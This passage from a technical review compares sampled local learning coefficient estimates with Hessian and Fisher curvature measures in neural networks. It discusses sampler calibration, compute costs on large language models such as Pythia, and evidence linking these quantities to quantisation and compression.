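A unit with a zero outgoing weight adds one curved direction. A unit with zero incoming weights adds three, one for each input, because GELU is approximately z/2 + z²/√(2π) near zero and the linear term dominates. Two such units together also add only three, because both produce linear functions of the same inputs. If their incoming weights change so that the linear terms cancel, the squared terms remain and the loss rises at fourth order. This happens in three coordinates, adding 3/4 to λ in total. The third solution has a lower Hessian rank than the second but a higher λ.

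The eigenvalue spectrum decays gradually and has no obvious cut-off. Muta and Imaizumi suggest that 2λ̂ could help decide which eigenvalues to treat as zero, because it roughly bounded the number of large eigenvalues in the GELU networks.

However, this rough bound is only weak evidence for their theorem that the Hessian rank is at most 2λ. If the loss is nearly quadratic, the quadratic formula makes 2λ̂ a soft count of the eigenvalues. At these settings, each eigenvalue above 0.15 adds at least about 0.9 to 2λ̂. We would therefore expect a working sampler to give a 2λ̂ of at least roughly the number of large eigenvalues, even without knowing the true λ. A stricter test of the theorem would also require the small eigenvalues, which the sampler partly leaves out.

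In the ReLU networks, where the results did not clearly support the bound, the kink at zero complicates the comparison. Four of the five solutions have units with zero incoming weights, which puts them exactly at the kink. Automatic differentiation usually gives ReLU a slope of 0 there, so the resulting Hessian would show no curvature for such a unit. But with Gaussian inputs and one hidden layer, moving the incoming weights w of a single such unit away from zero raises the squared error by v²|w|²/2, where v is the outgoing weight. A Hessian computed by automatic differentiation would therefore miss directions that the sampler can detect. Missing them would make the bound easier to satisfy, so it cannot explain a violation.

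Values of λ̂ are not comparable between studies either, because each sampler weights small eigenvalues differently. The table's last column estimates the eigenvalue that makes half its full contribution to λ̂. The estimate uses the quadratic formula and treats the finite chain as an extra spring of stiffness 1/(ηT).

| Study | nβ | γ | 1/(ηT) | Eigenvalue with half weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 30 | 200 | 5 | 7 |
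| Hoogland and colleagues, regression model | 67 | 67 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Cullen and colleagues | 30 | 5 | 14 | 0.6 |
| Muta and Imaizumi | 148 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.02 |

A direction with eigenvalue 0.1 would count almost fully in the last study but hardly at all in the first. Wang and colleagues accept that their values may be inaccurate and rely only on how those values rank the attention heads.

Modular addition offers a better test of the values of λ̂, because theory predicts λ for idealised networks. In *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, Panickssery and Vaintrob found that λ̂ grew linearly with the prime p in networks that generalised and roughly as p² in networks that only memorised, as theory predicts. λ̂ also behaved as expected when networks learned different numbers of internal circuits. Panickssery and Vaintrob note that estimates based on Hessian eigenvalues tend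 to overstate complexity in that situation.

This overstatement is consistent with the theorem that half the Hessian rank cannot exceed λ, because the theorem applies at an exact minimum and training usually stops short of one. Directions that would have no curvature at the minimum can then have small positive eigenvalues, and a count with a low threshold includes them.

Sampling can also produce clear errors. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports estimates for a small network that had grokked. With settings tuned for this network, λ̂ was 116.7 ± 2.2. With settings carried over from a GELU network, it was 157 ± 57, and estimates differed between chains. For a single feed-forward block, λ̂ was 147 ± 2, higher than the tuned estimate for the whole network. On a quadratic loss with the same sampler settings, part of a network cannot have a higher λ̂ than the whole, so the block estimate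 and the tuned whole-network estimate are probably not on the same scale.

For one dead unit, the LLC estimate was negative and no calibration setting worked. An LLC is never negative, so we can tell that the sampler was wrong without knowing the true value.

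## Cost and use on large language models

Sampling requires new calibration for each kind of model, and every trial run takes a lot of computation when the model has billions of parameters. A curvature measure could therefore reduce computation the most on large language models, though the reduction depends on the measure. The Hessian trace takes little computation at any model size, but a reliable rank or spectrum can take as much as sampling.

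### Gradients per checkpoint

Each SGLD step computes one minibatch gradient, so the number of gradients needed to estimate λ̂ is the number of chains times the number of steps per chain. Four chains with 100 burn-in steps and 200 recorded steps each take 1,200 gradients. Eight chains with 500 burn-in steps and 1,000 recorded steps each take 12,000. Some published settings fall outside this range. Hoogland and colleagues used 50,000 gradients per checkpoint on their small regression transformer. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) used only 400 on the larger members of Pythia, a family of open language models with public training checkpoints. Even so, one estimate for the 6.9-billion-parameter model took about 3.5 hours on an H200, a data-centre GPU with 141 GB of memory.

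A Hessian-vector product Hv takes about three times as much computation as a gradient on the same batch, measured in matrix multiplications. For each weight matrix, a gradient takes three multiplications: one for the layer's output, one to pass the error signal back and one for the gradient of the weights. To get Hv, automatic differentiation works backwards through all three, which adds two multiplications for each and brings the total to nine. A trace estimate from 100 products therefore takes about as much computation as 300 gradients.

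*Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods* (Fernandez, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) gives the time and memory for one Hessian-vector product, Hv, as proportional to the number of parameters. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, one vector of that length takes 27.6 GB in 32-bit numbers. A product needs room for four such vectors (the weights, v, the gradient and Hv), or about 110 GB. A sampler with RMSProp preconditioning also holds four: the current weights, w*, the gradient and the running average of squared gradients. The product needs more memory than the sampler because it must keep the intermediate values of the backward pass as well as those of the forward pass, which may force smaller batches.

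A large model may need far fewer than 100 random vectors. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, show that the relative error of a one-vector trace estimate shrinks as 1/√d if the mean eigenvalue and the mean squared eigenvalue stay fixed as the model grows. The error would not shrink like this if a few huge eigenvalues dominated the trace. When they estimated the spectrum of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, drawing a new random vector changed the result little, while drawing a new sample of text changed it more. It therefore seems better to pair each random vector with a fresh batch than to use many vectors on one batch.

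The Fisher trace takes even less compute with the first-derivative identity. O'Neill and colleagues used 64 backward passes per model, each on a single example, which together take about as much compute as two minibatches of 32.

### From products to a spectrum

The Lanczos method is the usual way to get eigenvalues of the Hessian H from Hessian-vector products. It starts with a random vector of length 1, multiplies it by H, subtracts the components along the vectors it already has, rescales what is left to length 1, and repeats. After k products it has k perpendicular directions. Restricted to these directions, H becomes a small k-by-k matrix T.

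The largest eigenvalues of T soon match those of H. The rest each stand for a whole group of eigenvalues of H. Let θ_j be the eigenvalues of T and ω_j the squared first entry of the j-th eigenvector. Then, averaged over random starting vectors,

Tr f(H) ≈ d·Σ ω_j f(θ_j)

for a smooth function f. For each starting vector v, scaled to length 1, the sum reproduces vᵀf(H)v exactly if f is a polynomial of degree at most 2k − 1. Choosing f(h) = h/(h + τ) gives MacKay's effective parameter count, and choosing a step function gives the numerical rank.

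The smaller the eigenvalues that have to be counted, the more products this takes. In Finzi and colleagues' worst-case bound for the trace of √H, the number of steps grows as the square root of the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. The same holds for MacKay's count, with τ in place of the smallest eigenvalue. In Wang and colleagues' small language model, the largest eigenvalue was about 5,000 and the eigenvalue with half weight in λ̂ was about 7, so the square root of their ratio is about 27. With τ = 0.01, it is about 700. The table assumes ten starting vectors and a number of steps equal to three times the square root in each case.

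| Measurement at one checkpoint | Work | Cost in minibatch gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 64 passes through one example each | 2 |
| Hessian trace | 100 products | 300 |
| λ̂, larger Pythia models | 4 chains × 100 steps | 400 |
| λ̂, moderate run | 4 chains × 300 steps | 1,200 |
| MacKay's count at τ = 7 | 10 starts × 80 products | 2,400 |
| λ̂, long run | 8 chains × 1,500 steps | 12,000 |
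| MacKay's count at τ = 0.01 | 10 starts × 2,100 products | 63,000 |

The Lanczos rows are overestimates of the compute needed, since Finzi and colleagues found that their estimates of the trace of √H settled after relatively few steps. But a step function is harder to approximate than either of these smooth functions, so a rank count at the same scale would need more products. Lanczos products must be computed one after another, whereas Hutchinson's random vectors and separate SGLD chains can be processed in parallel.

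Computing the eigenvectors themselves is infeasible for large models. Fernandez and colleagues estimate that storing 1,000 eigenvectors for a 13-million-parameter image classifier takes about 50 GB. Storing the same number for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model would take nearly 28 TB. The group's sketching method multiplies the Hessian by many random vectors in parallel and extracts the leading eigenvectors from the results. It recovered up to 1,500 eigenvectors for a network with 11.7 million parameters. They describe this as orders of magnitude beyond earlier work, though it is only about 0.01% of the spectrum.

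### Why the rank is hard to fix

A rank count is stable when a wide gap separates the large eigenvalues from the small ones. In large networks, the eigenvalues tend to decay gradually instead. Suppose the i-th largest eigenvalue is 1,000/i. A threshold of 1 gives a rank of 1,000 and a threshold of 0.5 gives 2,000, but nothing in the spectrum justifies choosing one threshold over the other.

Gradual decay also slows some algorithms. Orthogonal iteration, a standard way to find the top k eigenvectors, multiplies its error each round by the ratio of eigenvalue k + 1 to eigenvalue k. In this example the ratio at k = 1,000 is 0.999, so reducing the error tenfold takes about 2,300 rounds of 1,000 products each.

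The count also depends on the amount of text used. Finzi and colleagues computed the spectrum of the 70-million-parameter model on 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of the Pile, its training data. With less text, the largest eigenvalue grew and more of the spectrum became negative. A threshold set at 1% of the largest eigenvalue, for example, would therefore change with the sample size. To remove the negative part, they shifted every eigenvalue upwards by the size of the most negative one. This gave them an upper bound on the trace of √H, but the shift makes nearly all the eigenvalues positive, so the rank becomes meaningless.

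Rounding errors blur the spectrum near zero. Finzi and colleagues estimate the width of the blur as the relative rounding error times the root-mean-square eigenvalue, and give the relative rounding error times the largest eigenvalue as a loose upper limit. They use a rounding error of 10⁻⁷ and attribute it to 16-bit numbers, but that value fits 32-bit numbers, and the standard 16-bit format has a relative error of about 0.0005. If the largest eigenvalue is 5,000, the upper limit on the blur is 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic and 2.5 in 16-bit arithmetic. In some published studies, an eigenvalue of 2.5 contributes almost its full amount to λ̂.

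The error from replacing the step function with a polynomial also grows with model size. With 6.9 billion parameters, an error of one millionth at each near-zero eigenvalue adds about 6,900 to the estimated rank. MacKay's count has no sharp threshold, but it still depends on the text sample and the arithmetic used to compute it.

### Traces of fine-tuned and base models

The Fisher trace avoids these difficulties, and O'Neill and colleagues measured it on models with up to 32 billion parameters. Across nine base models from two families, those with a lower trace per parameter tended to have better task scores (rank correlation −0.90). But larger models also had a lower trace per parameter (correlation −0.95), and after controlling for size, the correlation with task scores was only about −0.15. Base models are also far from fitting these tasks perfectly, so their Fisher trace need not equal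 their Hessian trace.

Comparing fine-tuning runs of the same model gave a fairer test. In these runs, the trace fell as the ratio of learning rate to batch size rose, as theories of stochastic gradient descent predict. Among pairs of runs whose losses differed by less than 0.01, the flatter one had the better task score in 57% to 77% of cases, depending on the model and fine-tuning method. With more training epochs, however, a higher trace went with better scores on the trained task but weaker general instruction-following. These results show that the trace is practical at this scale and responds to training settings, but they concern task performance, not how well the trace tracks λ̂.

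### Compression in the Pythia models

The main evidence on λ̂ itself at this scale comes from Urdshals and colleagues, who compared it with how much compression each Pythia model tolerates. They start from the minimum description length principle, which measures a model by how short an encoding of the data it makes possible.

Suppose a sender and a receiver share a network architecture. The sender transmits a description of one trained network, followed by the data encoded with that network's predictions. A better network shortens the encoded data, but pinning down its parameters more precisely lengthens the description. In the code that Urdshals and colleagues construct, the description has length

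log(Vol(W)/V(ε)),

where Vol(W) is the volume of the whole parameter space and V(ε) is the volume of parameters whose predictions agree with the chosen network's to within ε. A network that occupies more volume gets a shorter description. With n examples, the best tolerance is about 1/n. A finer one lengthens the description without a matching saving on the data, and a coarser one adds more to the data than it saves. Putting ε = 1/n into the volume law gives a total excess over the ideal code of

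λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term,

where λ and m are the global coefficients. This is the same penalty as in the free energy. The theorem assumes independent examples and an architecture that can represent the true distribution exactly. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language.

They then argue less formally about quantisation, which rounds each weight to a grid. A grid with spacing s divides the parameter space into cells of volume s^d. If a cell should be no larger than the low-loss region around w*, then s^d ≤ V(ε), and the number of bits per weight is about

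b* ≈ (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε).

A cell can have the right volume and still extend outside the low-loss region. For example, the loss x² in two parameters x and y has λ = 1/2. The formula gives an average of ¼ log₂(1/ε) bits per weight, which is correct if the code uses all its bits for x. A uniform grid has the same spacing for both weights, so it needs ½ log₂(1/ε) bits for each.

The formula's predicted sizes are also far too small. Urdshals and colleagues report λ̂ values in the hundreds. With λ = 300, 6.9 billion parameters and their tolerance of ε = 0.5, the formula gives 0.00000004 bits per weight, whereas practical methods use around three or four. The missing bits must come from the volume law's constant c, which depends on curvature and is left out of the formula.

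The experiments used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 90,000. For quantisation, Urdshals and colleagues clipped the weights to a range from −M to M, rounded them to evenly spaced values and chose M to minimise the loss. They found the critical number of levels, which is the smallest that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. This number increased with λ̂, and a linear fit over selected ranges of checkpoints had an R² of at least 0.98. Other tolerances gave curves of similar shape. Setting M to the largest weight, instead of tuning it, gave worse fits.

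The other compression methods agreed less closely:

- **Factorisation** replaces weight matrices with products of smaller ones. Models with higher λ̂ mostly tolerated less of it, but for the largest model the relation flattened late in training.
- **Relative noise**, proportional to the size of each weight, behaved as expected: the tolerable amount mostly fell as λ̂ rose.
- **Absolute noise**, equal for all weights, had a more complicated relation to λ̂. Urdshals and colleagues suspect that changes in the size of the weights during training are responsible.
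- **Pruning** removed random attention heads, followed by 1,000 steps of retraining. The loss curves were too irregular to compare with λ̂.

An R² of 0.98 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both λ̂ and the critical number of levels rise during training. Plotting the number of levels against the training step gives similar curves, so any quantity that grows steadily during training could fit well. The study included no Hessian baseline, so it cannot show that λ̂ predicts compressibility better than curvature does.

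The λ̂ values also cover a wider region than the compression tests do. At nβ = 30, an estimate of 100 means that the sampled parameters raise the loss by an average of 3.3 nats per token. The tolerance of 0.5 corresponds to an estimate of 15. Urdshals and colleagues list unrealistic values for large networks among the problems of current practice, so they compare checkpoints of one model under fixed settings.

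### Why the trace should predict quantisation loss

Rounding to a fine grid acts much like adding small independent noise to every weight, and the average effect of such noise depends on the Hessian trace. With q levels between −M and M, the spacing is about 2M/q and the rounding errors have variance M²/(3q²). If the gradient term averages out, the loss rises by half this variance times the trace:

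M²·Tr(H)/(6q²).

Finzi and colleagues give a reason to neglect the gradient term. With random rounding that is correct on average, its expected value is zero, and in a high-dimensional model the actual value should be close to that. Setting the rise equal to ε gives the critical number of levels:

q* ≈ M·√(Tr(H)/(6ε)).

A fair baseline for the Pythia experiment would be M²·Tr(H). The trace alone ignores the range of the weights, which may be why λ̂ had a less simple relationship with absolute noise than with quantisation.

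The formula requires a loss that is close to quadratic up to a rise of 0.5, and enough quantization levels that most weights don't round to zero. Simple tests can check both conditions without second derivatives. If the loss is quadratic, doubling the noise level should quadruple the rise in loss. If rounding acts like noise of the same size, the critical noise level σ* and the critical number of levels q* should satisfy q*·σ*/M ≈ 0.58 at every checkpoint.

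The error from more elaborate rounding depends on how the Hessian's eigenvalues are distributed, as well as on their sum. Finzi and colleagues analyse a method that rotates the weights randomly, then rounds them one at a time, correcting for earlier errors at each step. Apart from a logarithmic factor, its error bound replaces Tr(H) with (Tr √H)²/d. If r eigenvalues are equal and the others are zero, this is r/d times the trace, so both low rank and low curvature reduce the bound.

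Finzi and colleagues argue that larger models are easier to compress because they require fewer bits per weight. This holds if Tr √H grows more slowly than √d, where d is the number of parameters. They conclude from their spectra only that it grows more slowly than d, which is a weaker condition, and the spectra they show come from a single 70-million-parameter model. The rounding method also takes too much computation to run on a whole network.

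### When a curvature proxy is defensible

No experiment has shown when a curvature measure can replace λ̂ in a large model. The conditions below are judgements based on evidence mostly from small networks.

The Hessian trace is a reasonable substitute for the local learning coefficient when tracking one model through training, if the architecture and parameterisation stay fixed and the aim is to find when changes happen or in what order. Neighbouring checkpoints are safer to compare than distant ones, because the scale of the weights and the model's confidence have less time to change. The trace worked up to the end of grokking in modular addition, but it missed some of the changes during training in the small language model.

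Estimating λ̂ at a subset of checkpoints can catch such failures. For a run with 100 checkpoints, estimating the trace at every checkpoint takes about 30,000 gradients. Adding ten λ̂ estimates of 4,000 gradients each brings the total to 70,000, compared with 400,000 for estimating λ̂ at every checkpoint. Some of the ten should fall where the trace barely moves, since checks made only at its peaks cannot reveal changes in λ̂ that occur while the trace is flat. Others should come from late in training, where λ̂ and the trace have diverged before. A few estimates should be repeated with a weaker spring and longer chains, because a stiff spring makes λ̂ follow the trace whatever the true LLC is. If λ̂ and the trace order the sampled checkpoints differently, the trace is not reliable for the remaining checkpoints.

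Comparing Hessian traces across architectures is much riskier. In *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers*, Gai, Huang and Wu (2026) compared a standard transformer with variants that carry extra information from layer to layer. They divided each Hessian trace by the number of parameters and called the result scale-invariant, but it still depends on how the weights are scaled. The division also changes the size of the gap between models. The standard model has 124 million parameters and the best variant about 163 million, so a 2.2-fold difference in trace per parameter is only a 1.7-fold difference in total trace. The flattest of the main variants did not have the lowest loss. When they trained the best variant with a method that seeks flat minima, its trace per parameter fell by more than half, but its loss rose slightly, from 2.934 to 2.940.

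Neither the Hessian trace nor half the numerical rank is enough to support a claim about absolute complexity, because the trace has the wrong scale and half the rank depends on the threshold, the text sample and the numerical precision. Sampling does not guarantee a reliable value either, as the Pythia estimates show. To be credible, an estimate of λ would need to stay stable as the localizing spring weakens and the sampling chains lengthen. Preferably, the same settings would also be tested on a network whose LLC is known.

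Redundant units are the worst case for curvature-based measures because they can create the crossings at which half the Hessian rank falls below λ. To tell whether training has removed a unit or only left it idle, a researcher should sample that unit's weights and compare λ̂ with the value the quadratic formula predicts from the Hessian block for those weights. A single unit's block is small enough to compute in full, so the comparison needs neither Lanczos nor a rank threshold.
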